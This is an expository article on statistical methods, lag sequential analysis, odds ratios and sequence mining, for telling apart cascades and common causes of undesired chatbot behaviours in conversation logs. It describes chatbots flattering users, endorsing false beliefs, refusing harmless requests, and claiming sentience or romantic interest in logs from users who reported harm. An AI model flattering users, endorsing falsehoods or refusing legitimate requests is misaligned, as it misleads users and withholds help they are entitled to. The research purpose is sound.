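# Using the order of undesired chatbot behaviours in conversation logs to tell a cascade from a common cause

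## What could it mean that one bad behaviour tends to come before another?

Chatbots sometimes behave in ways that nobody wants, such as praising people excessively, agreeing with false claims, apologising repeatedly or refusing harmless requests. Two of these behaviours may turn up in the same conversations, with one usually coming first. The earlier behaviour may bring on the later one, or something else may produce both. The conversation records would look much the same in either case.

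Flattery and validation of a false belief can serve as an example. Flattery (A) is exaggerated praise of the user, as when someone writes "Here is my plan for the vegetable bed" and the assistant answers "You have the eye of a born designer." Validation of a false belief (V) is the assistant's endorsement of an untrue claim, as when a user asks "Tomatoes need no water once they flower, right?" and the assistant answers "Right, you can stop watering now." Researchers class both as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, and a single reply can contain both. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that calls the user brilliant and agrees. They count such agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt, which excludes mistakes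 made from ignorance. Sympathy should also be excluded, because an assistant that tells a tired user "that sounds exhausting" has not endorsed the user's theory of what causes the tiredness. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, scores unwarranted agreement separately from genuine empathy.

The other pair is apology and over-refusal. An apology, P, is an expression of regret, such as replying "I'm so sorry about that" when a user says "The second link doesn't open." Over-refusal, R, means declining a request that the assistant should have answered, such as replying "I can't help with harming living things" when a user asks how to get rid of the aphids on their roses. An apology is often part of the refusal itself, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't", so it can usefully be counted as coming before a refusal only if it appears in an earlier message.

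### What a labelled log looks like

A turn is one message by one speaker, so a conversation alternates between user turns and assistant turns. A behaviour label is a yes-or-no mark that a given turn shows a given behaviour; a person makes it, or a second language model does. An invented conversation of eight turns might come out like this:

| Position | Speaker | Flattery (A) | Validation (V) | Apology (P) | Over-refusal (R) |
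|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | assistant | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | user | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | assistant | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | user | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | assistant | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | user | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | assistant | no | no | no | yes |

The flattery is in turn 2 and the validation in turn 6, so the lag, the number of turns from the earlier behaviour to the later one, is 4. The lag from the apology to the over-refusal is 2. In turn 6 the assistant apologises for having corrected the user and adopts the false claim in the same message, so V and P have no order in the labels. Real logs have the same shape but more columns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used 28 codes, some for user messages and some for the chatbot's.

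A lead-lag order is the tendency of one behaviour to appear before another within the same conversation. Establishing it takes many conversations, because a single conversation gives only a sequence. The table has no columns for the topic, the user's mood or the persona that the model has adopted.

### Four explanations of the same order

Suppose A comes before V in most of the conversations that contain both. Each explanation in the table below can account for that pattern, but they differ in what would happen to V if someone prevented A.

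| Explanation | Diagram | V without A, if the user can reply differently | V without A, if the user's turns stay as logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cascade | A → V | rarer | rarer |
| Cascade through the user | A → user's reply → V | rarer | unchanged |
| Common cause | A ← X → V | unchanged | unchanged |
| Lateness | position in the conversation → V; no arrow touches A | unchanged | unchanged |

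In a cascade, an earlier behaviour raises the chance of a later one, so preventing the earlier one would make the later one rarer. This can happen directly, because the model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Flattery in turn 2 is therefore part of the input for turn 6, and a conversation that contains flattery may be more likely to continue with agreement than with correction.

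There is good evidence that a model's earlier words can directly affect its later ones, though many earlier replies have no effect on the outcome. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's previous turn, for example in reply to whether chess is a sport, and measured how the answer shifted on a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that word, so any shift had to come from it. Answers shifted in all 22 models, though not always towards consistency. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks by replacing all of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replaying the recorded user messages and scoring the new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the score rose by an average of 0.027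 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, the replacement made no difference to the result at 57.6% of the positions they tested.

Neither experiment involved flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues came closer by pushing the models' internal activity towards praise. Agreement with false claims barely changed, which counts mildly against the direct route. However, their main tests looked at praise and agreement within a single reply, mostly about sums and simple facts, so praise from several turns earlier could still affect agreement.

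In a cascade through the user, the assistant's flattery changes what the user writes, which changes what the assistant does next. Someone who was only wondering about the tomatoes may, after a compliment, state the idea as fact. For refusals, the effect of the user's message on the assistant's next reply is well documented. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations that opened with a harmless request that looked harmful, and scripted the kind of reply the user gave afterwards. When the user explained the harmless purpose, the 14 models eventually supplied between 37.0% and 75.2% of the information the user needed. When the user only pushed back, rephrased the question or briefly acknowledged the reply, they supplied between 15.3% and 49.6%. Because the researchers chose the kind of reply, they can attribute the difference to what the user wrote.

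The evidence that an apology affects the user is weaker. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a dead end in which a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word and the user escalates or stops writing, but that concerns refusals, not apologies. The replays by Li and colleagues also do not measure any influence that runs through the user, because they keep the user's messages fixed.

A common cause is a third factor, X in the diagram, that produces both behaviours, so preventing one would leave the other unchanged. If the labels do not record this factor, it is a hidden state, and it may change during a conversation. A common cause can produce a steady order because its two effects can take different amounts of time to appear. For example, a user excited about a get-rich scheme draws praise from the assistant with the opening message, but makes a false claim about returns only when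 the conversation turns to figures. Without the praise, the user would still make the claim, and the assistant might well still endorse it.

A change in the model's persona is another possible common cause. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the term persona drift for a model's gradual move away from the personality its provider specified. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured such drift from the internal activity of three models. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near their default helpful character when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate test on one of the models, the further it was from that default in one reply, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Such drift could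 plausibly cause praise first and endorsement of false beliefs a few turns later. However, the model's distance from its default depended mostly on the latest user message, which earlier flattery may have shaped. If so, the persona is a link in a cascade from A to V.

The common cause of apologies and refusals might simply be the model's release date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. These were refusals of harmful requests, so they are not over-refusals. But if the older models also over-refused more, an archive that mixes model years would have P and R in the same conversations because of model age alone.

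The remaining explanation is lateness, meaning that V becomes more likely as a conversation goes on, whatever A does. In an invented example, every conversation has four assistant turns and contains one A and one V. A is equally likely to fall on any of the four turns, while V falls on them with chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, independently of A. A then comes before V in 50% of conversations, after it in 25%, and on the same turn in 25%. Lateness alone therefore makes A come first twice as often as V, even though the two behaviours are unconnected.

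There is some evidence that V is more likely late in a conversation. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), when users offered no evidence, models gave way to them on medical matters in 1.99% of single-turn trials and 8.69% of multi-turn trials. In a conversation from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), the model corrects the myth that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps, holds out through three rounds of pushback, and gives in on its fifth reply. But lateness alone is a poor explanation, because several things grow with the length of a conversation. The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separated the effect of length from that of the model's own earlier errors by planting errors in its previous replies. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, in addition to the loss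 from length itself. Part of what looks like an effect of lateness can therefore be a cascade of the model's own mistakes.

### Why order is evidence and not proof

An effect cannot precede its cause, so if the assistant flatters in turn 2 and first validates in turn 6, the validation did not cause the flattery. This rules out the arrow V → A for that conversation, which a count of how often A and V occur in the same conversation could not do. But the order is still consistent with every diagram in the table.

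The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of what a correlation leaves open, in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out. Suppose two events occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict:

p(A and V) > p(A) × p(V)

Then A causes V, or V causes A, or some earlier factor C causes both. In the last case C "screens off" A from V, meaning that once we know whether C is present, A tells us nothing further about V:

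p(A and V | C) = p(A | C) × p(V | C)

and the same holds where C is absent. Reichenbach's illustration is a theatre troupe whose two leads usually eat together. Say the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights; the actual figure is 7.3%. Neither actor infected the other.

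Applied to a chatbot log, the principle implies that if flattery and validation are correlated, either one leads to the other or both have a common cause. Their order rules out a cascade from the later behaviour to the earlier one, but it can't distinguish a forward cascade from a common cause. In the encyclopedia's other example, a barometer falls and a storm frequently follows. The order is reliable, but holding the mercury in place would not prevent the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

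The principle explains why two behaviours occur together, but not the order they occur in. In the lateness example, every conversation contains both A and V, so there is no correlation across conversations to explain, yet one order is twice as common as the other. An analyst therefore has to check both co-occurrence and order. Screening off also does not identify a common cause by itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*). If flattery affects validation only through the user's reply, knowing the reply also makes the flattery uninformative about validation. Timing helps here too, because a reply written after the flattery cannot have caused it and so cannot be the common cause.

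According to an older article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach's principle "does not appear to be universally valid". Even where it holds, it concerns patterns and not single cases. When both actors are ill, the chance that the food was tainted is about 88%, so in roughly one such case in eight it was not. Likewise, the obvious explanation may be wrong for any one transcript in which praise comes before a false endorsement. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, call dependence over time necessary but not sufficient for causal influence. The same caution applies to Granger causality, the usual statistical test of whether one series helps to predict another.

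### What hangs on the answer

A developer can stop a cascade by preventing its first step. If flattery leads to false agreement, training the model to flatter less will also reduce the false agreement. Flattery is probably easier to spot, since nobody has to check a fact to recognise it. If both behaviours have a common cause, the developer has to address that cause. Lu and colleagues tried something like this when they held the models' internal activity within the range typical of the default persona. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get round the safety training by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability and without training against any particular harmful answer.

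Mistaking a common cause for a cascade can do more harm than wasting effort. If a drifting persona causes both praise and false agreement, the praise is a useful early warning. Training it away would then leave false agreement just as frequent and give the developer less warning of it.

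## How is the order of two behaviours measured?

An observer who records the actions of a mother and her baby in order may want to know whether one kind of action tends to follow another. In the 1970s Gene Sackett, a psychologist who studied infants and monkeys, developed lag sequential analysis to answer this question. The method counts how often one behaviour follows another at a given lag and compares that count with the number expected by chance.

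John Gottman applied it to married couples. To find out whether wives answer negative remarks in kind, a researcher compares how often a wife is negative in general with how often she is negative straight after her husband has been. The University of Oregon's *Lecture Plan*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates this with data Gottman reported in 1980 on couples who had two discussions. If one spouse tended to answer negativity in kind in the first discussion, the other often did so in the second (correlations of 0.54 and 0.62), and it apparently mattered little who started.

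Ordinary statistical tests assume that observations are independent of each other. Sequential analysis detects dependence by comparing observed frequencies with expected ones (Bakeman and Gottman, 2009, *Issues in sequential analysis*).

### A worked example

In an invented example, an analyst has 1,000 pairs of consecutive assistant turns. The lag within each pair is 2 because a user turn lies between the two assistant turns. Flattery (A) occurs in the first turn of 100 pairs, and validation of a false belief (V) occurs in the second turn of 60 pairs.

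| First turn of the pair | V in the next assistant turn | No V | Total | Share with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 15 | 85 | 100 | 15% |
| No flattery | 45 | 855 | 900 | 5% |
| All pairs | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 6% |

Validation is three times as frequent after flattery as after other turns. Researchers often report the odds ratio instead. The odds of validation are the number of turns with it divided by the number without it, which is 15/85 after flattery and 45/855 after other turns, so the odds ratio is about 3.35. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of percentages when behaviours are rare, but the two can differ greatly when behaviours are common. For example, a rise from 50% to 90% is a ratio of 1.8 but an odds ratio of 9.

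Chance could also produce some difference between the two rows. If flattery made no difference, about 6 of the 100 turns after it would contain V, since V occurs in 6% of all the second turns. The actual number is 15, an excess of 9. The adjusted residual divides this excess by the typical size of a chance fluctuation:

z = (15 − 6) / √(6 × (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.10)) ≈ 4.0

Here 0.06 is the share of pairs with V in the second turn, and 0.10 is the share with flattery in the first. If the pairs were independent, chance would give a value beyond about ±2 one time in 20, and a value beyond ±4 less than one time in 10,000.

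The last factor, (1 − 0.10), is a correction that Paul Allison and Jeffrey Liker published in 1982. The earlier formula treated the 6% as a known constant, although the analyst has to estimate it from the same 1,000 pairs. The correction hardly matters in this example, where the earlier formula gives 3.8. But if half of all turns contained flattery, the earlier formula would give a value about 30% too small, and the analyst might miss a real association.

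The analyst should then count in the other direction, to see whether flattery also tends to follow validation:

| First turn of the pair | A in the next assistant turn | No A | Total | Share with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 6 | 54 | 60 | 10% |
| No validation | 94 | 846 | 940 | 10% |

Flattery is equally common after both kinds of turn, so the odds ratio is 1 and the residual is 0. In this invented log, V tends to follow A, but not the reverse.

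The second table is needed because the first can't show whether the two behaviours tend to occur in a particular order or merely occur together. If excitable users drew more flattery and more validation throughout their conversations, both tables would show an association. An association in only one table is therefore evidence against a common cause that stays constant during the conversation, but not against one that causes flattery first and validation a turn later.

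In real data, the strongest pattern is often a behaviour following itself. *Get started with lagdynamics*, a guide to a software package for this kind of analysis, uses weekly records of 136 students, with each week classed as active, average or disengaged. One disengaged week followed another 157 times, against an expected 60. Only three transitions were significantly more frequent than expected, and in each of them a state followed itself. Allison and Liker warned that an analyst who ignores such repetition can mistake it for an effect of the other behaviour.

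Each week in the student data has exactly one state, whereas an assistant turn in a chat log can contain flattery, validation, both or neither. The analyst of a chat log therefore needs a separate pair of tables for each pair of behaviours.

The residual of 4.0 also depends on treating the 1,000 pairs as independent, which they are not. A conversation with ten assistant turns supplies nine pairs, and eight of its turns appear in two pairs each. If all 15 cases of validation after flattery came from three long conversations, the table would mostly reflect those three conversations.

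### Next turn, next few turns or first appearance

The simplest choice is to count only the next turn. In *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat*, Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025) sorted students' prompts to an AI into types such as instructing, specifying and disagreeing, and analysed which type followed which. The students mostly gave one instruction after another and seldom negotiated. The method assumes that the next step depends only on the present one. Saqr and colleagues defend this assumption partly by comparing it with a language model's limited context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

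That defence doesn't work well for flattery and validation, because flattery from several turns earlier is usually still in the model's input. A next-turn count would miss the sequence in the earlier eight-turn example, where an ordinary reply comes between the flattery and the validation.

The second option is to check whether V appears at least once within the next K turns. This catches delayed effects, but it also catches more coincidences as K grows. If V occurs independently in 6% of assistant turns, the chance of at least one V in the next K is 1 − 0.94^K. That is 6% for one turn, 17% for three and 46% for ten. The analyst therefore has to compare the result with a baseline for the same K. The analyst should also choose K before looking at the results, because trying several values and reporting the best makes a chance finding more likely.

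The analyst must also decide what to do with turns that have no labelled behaviour. In *The Relative Accuracy and Interpretability of Five Sequential Analysis Methods*, Lloyd, Yoder and colleagues used simulated data to compare methods including next-event counts, time windows and two new versions of the next-event count that include pauses. In a chat log, unlabelled turns correspond to these pauses. If the analyst deletes them, V counts as the next event after A even when twenty ordinary replies separate the two.

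The third option is to find the first A and the first V in each conversation and see which came earlier. Each conversation then counts once, so a few long ones can't dominate. The three measures can disagree about the same conversation, as these invented cases of five assistant turns show:

| Assistant turns 1 to 5 | V in the turn after an A? | V within three turns after an A? | First to appear |
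|---|---|---|---|
| A, –, V, –, – | no | yes | A |
| A, V, A, –, – | yes | yes | A |
| V, A, V, –, – | yes | yes | V |
| –, A and V, –, –, – | no | no | tie |

First appearance has a serious weakness, which is that the commoner behaviour usually comes first even if the two are unconnected. Suppose flattery occurs in 40% of assistant turns and validation in 10%, independently of each other and of earlier turns. There are four possibilities for any one turn:

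- flattery only: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- validation only: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- both: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- neither: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

If each turn has a 40% chance of containing flattery and an independent 10% chance of containing validation, flattery appears alone in 36% of turns and at least one of the two appears in 46%. In a conversation that continues until at least one appears, flattery therefore comes first with probability 0.36/0.46, or 78%. Validation comes first in 13% of conversations, and the two first appear in the same turn in the remaining 9%. Flattery comes first six times as often as validation, although neither affects the other.

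The correct baseline also depends on conversation length. With the same rates but only four assistant turns, flattery comes first in 48% of conversations that contain both behaviours, validation comes first in 25%, and the two tie in 27%. Short conversations leave less time for a rare behaviour to appear after a common one, so the conversations that contain both are a selected group.

A within-conversation shuffle solves both problems. The analyst randomly reorders the labelled assistant turns within each conversation many times and counts how often A comes first. Each conversation keeps its length and its number of As and Vs, so the shuffled versions give a suitable baseline. Software for lag sequential analysis often includes similar tests; *LagSequential*, for example, calculates significance from randomisation as well as from formulas. However, shuffling also removes any tendency for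 V to come late in a conversation, so A can still appear to lead just because V tends to come late.

### The order of behaviours in 19 users' chat logs

Moore and colleagues used the second option, counting within a window, on real chatbot logs in their study of delusional conversations. The logs came from 19 users, found through a survey and a support organisation, who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. A language model applied the 28 codes, and its labels agreed moderately with those of human raters. Two users supplied 48% of the messages, so any figure calculated over the whole collection depends heavily on them.

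Moore and colleagues had to decide how to order the messages, because ChatGPT, which most of these users used, stores a conversation as a branching tree. A new branch starts when a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply. The researchers followed one branch of each tree, normally the one that was current when the user exported the log. They left out replies on other branches, as well as hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can influence what the chatbot writes.

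For each pair of codes X and Y, they looked at every message with X and checked whether Y appeared at least once in the next three messages. They then compared the result with a baseline. If p is the share of messages with Y, the baseline is the chance of at least one Y in three independent messages:

baseline = 1 − (1 − p)³

The calculation adds two imaginary cases that follow the baseline, to keep rare pairs from giving extreme results. If X occurred n times and Y followed s times, the estimated probability is (s + 2 × baseline) / (n + 2). With a baseline of 30%, a single X followed by Y gives an estimate of 53% instead of 100%. With a thousand occurrences of X, the adjustment makes almost no difference.

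After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do the same within three messages, the largest result in the text. It was also 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient, while users' own expressions of delusion became less common (0.4 times). After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the figures were 2.3 for claims of sentience, 1.5 for romantic interest and 1.3 for false claims about its abilities. The 2.3 result is the closest of these to validation of a false belief, because the user assumes that the chatbot has a mind and the chatbot then confirms it.

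The words "more likely" are misleading here, although Moore and colleagues repeat them in their online summary. In the chart's caption they call the same numbers odds ratios, and the arithmetic supports this. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, which is 11.5% of all messages. That gives a baseline of about 31%, and 7.4 times that would be well over 100%. Read as an odds ratio, 7.4 means a rise from 31% to about 77%, or two and a half times. If the base rate is instead the share of the chatbot's own messages, and these are about half of the total, the rise is from 54% to 90%. Either way, the chatbot's romantic messages become much more common after the user's, but far less than seven times as common.

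The baseline formula assumes that messages are independent, but romantic messages come in clusters, so a random stretch of three messages is less likely to contain one than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, if a behaviour appeared in every message of a tenth of the conversations and in none of the others, a stretch of three messages would contain it 10% of the time, whereas the formula gives 27%. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is inaccurate and argue that it should only make the associations look weaker.

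The baseline comes from the whole collection, which is a more important problem for the question of order. Some users carried on romantic role-play, while others worked on theories of physics. In a conversation full of romance, any message is more likely than average to be followed by a romantic one. The 7.4 therefore reflects both how much the user's romantic message changes what comes next and how much romantic conversations differ from the others. A baseline from other messages in the same conversations would help to separate these effects, as would counting the reverse, how often users became romantic after the chatbot did.

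The published intervals probably understate the uncertainty in these figures, because the method treats every occurrence of X as a separate trial even though many of the three-message windows overlap and a large share of them come from a few users.

A heatmap in the paper's appendix uses colour to show how much more or less often each code followed every other code than the baseline predicts. The most relevant transitions here are those between the chatbot's "positive affirmation" of the user, which covers encouragement and reassurance as well as praise, and its endorsement of delusions. The text gives no figure for either direction.

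The base rates suggest that this pair would reveal little anyway. Averaged over users, the chatbot was affirming in 65% of its messages and endorsed delusions in 29%. If affirming messages were independent of each other, 96% of runs of three chatbot messages would contain at least one, so almost any behaviour would have affirmation shortly before and shortly after it. Comparing first appearances would be even worse. At these rates, with no connection between the two behaviours, affirmation would come first in 61% of long conversations and endorsement in only 14%, with ties in the rest. Someone reading the logs would often see what looked like affirmation leading to the endorsement of delusions.

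Moore and colleagues also examined whether certain behaviours came before longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this regression to the messages in which the code could occur:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The exponential of β₁ is the ratio of the remaining conversation length after a message with the code to that after a message without it, at the same relative position. The ratio was more than two for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. The chatbot's false claims about its sentience and abilities were also associated with longer conversations. Unlike the transition counts, the regression has margins of error that account for many messages coming from the same user.

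This regression mostly compares long conversations with short ones, rather than measuring what happens after a romantic message. The number of messages remaining is the total length multiplied by the fraction still to come. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and a conversation of 20 has 10, regardless of what was just written. Once the regression holds the fraction constant, the remaining length can differ only because the total length differs. The result would be the same whether romance prolonged conversations or people who were already attached to the chatbot both talked for longer and became romantic.

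The researchers' wording varies on this point. In the abstract, they write that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", and in the discussion they say that their work shows correlations and that causal links still need research. In the conclusion, however, they claim that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". They also describe beliefs about the chatbot's sentience and romantic attachment as "upstream of other delusions", which would make them the first step of a cascade. They base that judgement on reading the transcripts and do not test it with the transition counts or the regression.

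## What can sequence mining find that pairs of turns miss?

A cascade can have more than two steps, and tables of pairs can't show whether all the steps occur in the same conversation. Suppose that in 100 conversations the assistant flatters a user, who then states a doubtful idea as fact. In 100 others, the user states such an idea without being flattered, and the assistant validates it. Tables of consecutive turns would link flattery to the user's claim and the claim to validation, even though no conversation contains all three. Studies of chatbot use often examine only pairs. Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Task*, modelled 2,969 sequences of students' work with an AI helper using a method that, as they acknowledge, captures only the step from one state to the next.

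Sequence mining, which began with shopping records, searches for ordered patterns longer than a pair. In *Mining Sequential Patterns*, Srikant and Agrawal give the example of a book club where 5% of customers bought *Foundation*, then *Foundation and Empire*, then *Second Foundation*. Customers who bought other books in between still count. The 5% is the pattern's support, the share of sequences that contain it. The analyst chooses a minimum support, and the software lists every pattern that reaches it.

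Each conversation is a sequence of sets, one for each assistant turn, containing the behaviours in that turn. A set can be empty. A pattern is also a sequence of sets, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A conversation contains the pattern if it has turns j₁ < j₂ < … < jₙ such that turn j₁ includes everything in a₁, turn j₂ includes everything in a₂, and so on. The eight-turn conversation at the start contains "A, then V and P together, then R". It also contains "A then R", but not "V then P", because V and P occur in the same turn. A pattern's support is the number of conversations that contain it, so repeats within a conversation don't add to it.

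Srikant and Agrawal also let the analyst limit the gap between steps. In their example, a book club probably doesn't care if someone buys a sequel three years after the first book. Similarly, an analyst of chat logs may not care about a validation that comes 200 turns after a compliment.

Counting each conversation once is less useful when a conversation runs to thousands of messages. *Discovery of Frequent Episodes in Event Sequences* (Mannila, Toivonen and Verkamo, 1997) deals with a similar problem in telephone networks, which produce one long stream of alarms. The method slides a fixed-width window along the stream and measures the share of windows that contain a pattern, called an episode. A serial episode has a fixed order, while a parallel episode only requires the events to fall in the same window. Comparing the two shares shows how consistently events that occur together follow the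 same order. The windows overlap heavily, so they aren't independent observations.

Both papers also describe what data miners now call confidence. This is the share of cases containing the first part of a pattern that also contain the whole pattern. In an example from Mannila and colleagues, 4.2% of windows contain both events A and B, and 4.0% contain A and B followed by C. The confidence that C will follow is 4.0/4.2, or about 95%.

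### PrefixSpan on five conversations

The main algorithms differ in how they search. Srikant and Agrawal's GSP builds candidate patterns from shorter frequent ones and makes another pass through the data to count each new length. This works because, when there is no limit on gaps, a pattern can't be more frequent than any of its parts. Zaki's *SPADE* (2001) splits the search into smaller problems and needs only three passes. *Mining Sequential Patterns by Pattern-Growth* (Pei, Han and colleagues, 2004) describes PrefixSpan, which takes a frequent beginning, keeps only what comes after it in each sequence, and looks for frequent continuations there, without generating candidates.

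PrefixSpan is simple enough to run by hand on five invented conversations, with a minimum support of 3. Each letter is one assistant turn.

| Conversation | Assistant turns | Left after the first A | Left after the first V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, V | V | nothing |
| 2 | A, P, V | P, V | nothing |
| 3 | V, A | nothing | A |
| 4 | P, R | (no A) | (no V) |
| 5 | A, V, R | V, R | R |

The first pass counts single behaviours. A and V each occur in four conversations, and P and R in two each. No pattern that includes P or R can reach 3, so only patterns made of A and V remain possible.

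The third column shows the next step, the projection on A. V occurs in three of the remainders, so "A then V" has support 3 and qualifies. Only the R in conversation 5 remains after "A then V", so this branch ends. A occurs once in the projection on V, so "V then A" has support 1 and fails. The complete result is A (4), V (4) and "A then V" (3).

GSP and SPADE would return the same list but differ in computing time. That difference mattered for the web records of 29,369 customers that Pei and colleagues processed on a 2004-era computer, but it should rarely matter for a few thousand labelled conversations.

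The settings matter more. If the analyst required V in the next assistant turn, conversation 2 would no longer count, and "A then V" would drop out because its support would fall to 2. The minimum support also excludes "P then R", although one of the two conversations with an apology later contains a refusal. A high threshold removes patterns that involve rare behaviours, which include some of the worst chatbot behaviours.

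### Why frequent patterns need not mean anything

Three against one is weak evidence that A tends to come first. Only four conversations contain both behaviours, and if the order in each were a coin toss, "A then V" would come up at least three times in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%. The confidence is also unimpressive, because V follows A in 75% of the conversations with A (three of four), but V occurs in 80% of all the conversations.

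Larger logs don't solve this, because behaviours that are frequent on their own form frequent patterns by chance. Suppose affirmation and endorsement of delusions occurred at the rates in the logs from Moore and colleagues (65% and 29%), but independently of each other and of earlier turns, in conversations with ten assistant turns. "Affirmation then endorsement" and "endorsement then affirmation" would each have a support of 94%.

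When rates stay constant, the two supports are equal, so the more common behaviour has no advantage, though it has a large one when the analyst compares first appearances. An analyst can therefore learn something from the difference between the two supports, but nothing from the size of either. The difference can still mislead if one behaviour tends to come late, and there is little room for a difference when both supports are near 94%.

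Testing many possible patterns also produces false findings. The 28 codes that Moore and colleagues used form 28 × 27 = 756 ordered pairs of different codes. If no two codes were related and the analyst tested each pair at the 5% level, about 38 pairs would appear significant. For the 28 × 27 × 26 = 19,656 ordered triples, there would be about 983 false findings. Many would sound plausible, because it is easy to think of a reason why one bad behaviour should lead to another.

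The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A pair would then need a p-value below 0.00007, and a triple would need one below 0.000003. This keeps the chance of even one false finding under 5%, but it will miss weak links.

False-discovery control is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported patterns below a chosen level, such as 5%. In the standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

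p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

where m is the number of tests and k is the position in the list. The analyst then reports the first k patterns. Among 756 pairs, the tenth smallest p-value would have to be no more than about 0.00066. An analyst who skipped this step and reported 60 pairs at the ordinary 5% level should expect more than half of them to be false.

The within-conversation shuffle can also correct for searching many patterns. The analyst runs the entire search on each of a thousand shuffled logs and records the strongest pattern in each. A pattern in the real log counts only if it is stronger than the strongest pattern in at least 95% of the shuffled logs. This suits sequence mining because overlapping patterns, such as "A then V", "A then V then R" and "A then P then V", rise and fall together, and the shuffled logs contain the same overlaps.

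The analyst can also search for patterns in one half of the data and test them on the other. If the search suggests ten patterns, the analyst needs to run only ten tests on the second half. The two halves should contain different users, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. This split would be difficult with logs from as few users as Moore and colleagues had.

### Learners talking to a chatbot

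*Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these remedies to chatbot conversations. Twelve pupils aged 14 to 15 at a school in China practised spoken English with a voice chatbot. Two teachers labelled 6,957 acts, such as questions, responses and corrections, in 70 sessions. Half the sessions came from the six pupils who improved most and half from the other six. The behaviours were ordinary teaching moves rather than failures, but the method would be the same for flattery and validation.

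The researchers searched for patterns of two to four steps that occurred in at least 20% of sessions, with a maximum gap of 1, and found 107. They kept the nine whose support differed by at least ten sessions between the two groups. They tested these nine by shuffling pupils rather than sessions, so that several sessions from one child weren't counted as independent evidence, and corrected for nine tests. Two patterns remained significant. In the first, the chatbot asks a question, the pupil responds, and the chatbot signals an error and invites the pupil to correct it. The second is the same pattern followed by another question. Each occurred in 28 of the 35 high-progress sessions and 15 of the 35 low-progress ones (adjusted p = 0.041).

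These amount to one finding, because the two patterns have identical support in each group. The correction is also too lenient. He and colleagues chose the nine patterns for their large group differences and then tested those differences on the same sessions, so the correction should have covered all 107 patterns. With so few pupils, no pattern could have passed a Bonferroni correction of that size. Twelve pupils can form two groups of six in only 924 ways, so shuffling whole pupils can't give a p-value below about 0.001, and 107 times that is about 0.12. However, Bonferroni is overly strict when patterns overlap, and He and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

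They also argue that the difference appeared only in the sequences, since the two groups received invitations to self-correct about equally often (2.7% and 2.1% of acts, not a significant difference). The numbers don't quite establish this, because the frequency test counted acts, whereas support counts sessions. Questions and responses made up more than half of all acts, so almost any invitation to self-correct would have had a question and a response before it. The pattern may therefore show only that more of the high-progress sessions contained at least one such invitation. The longer pattern also added little to the pair "response, then invitation to self-correct", which occurred in 28 and 17 sessions, with an adjusted p of 0.063. A difference of two sessions was enough to bring the three-step pattern below 0.05.

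### Failures in agent logs

Work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, comes closer to studying undesired behaviour but mostly leaves out the order. *Gym-Anything* (2026) searched for 15 recurring patterns in agents' runs and counted how often each was present. Agents abandoned the main interface for other tools in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, but these counts don't show whether the switch came before or after things went wrong. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a language model marked only the earliest clearly wrong step of each failed run, so the labels can't show the order in which failures occurred.

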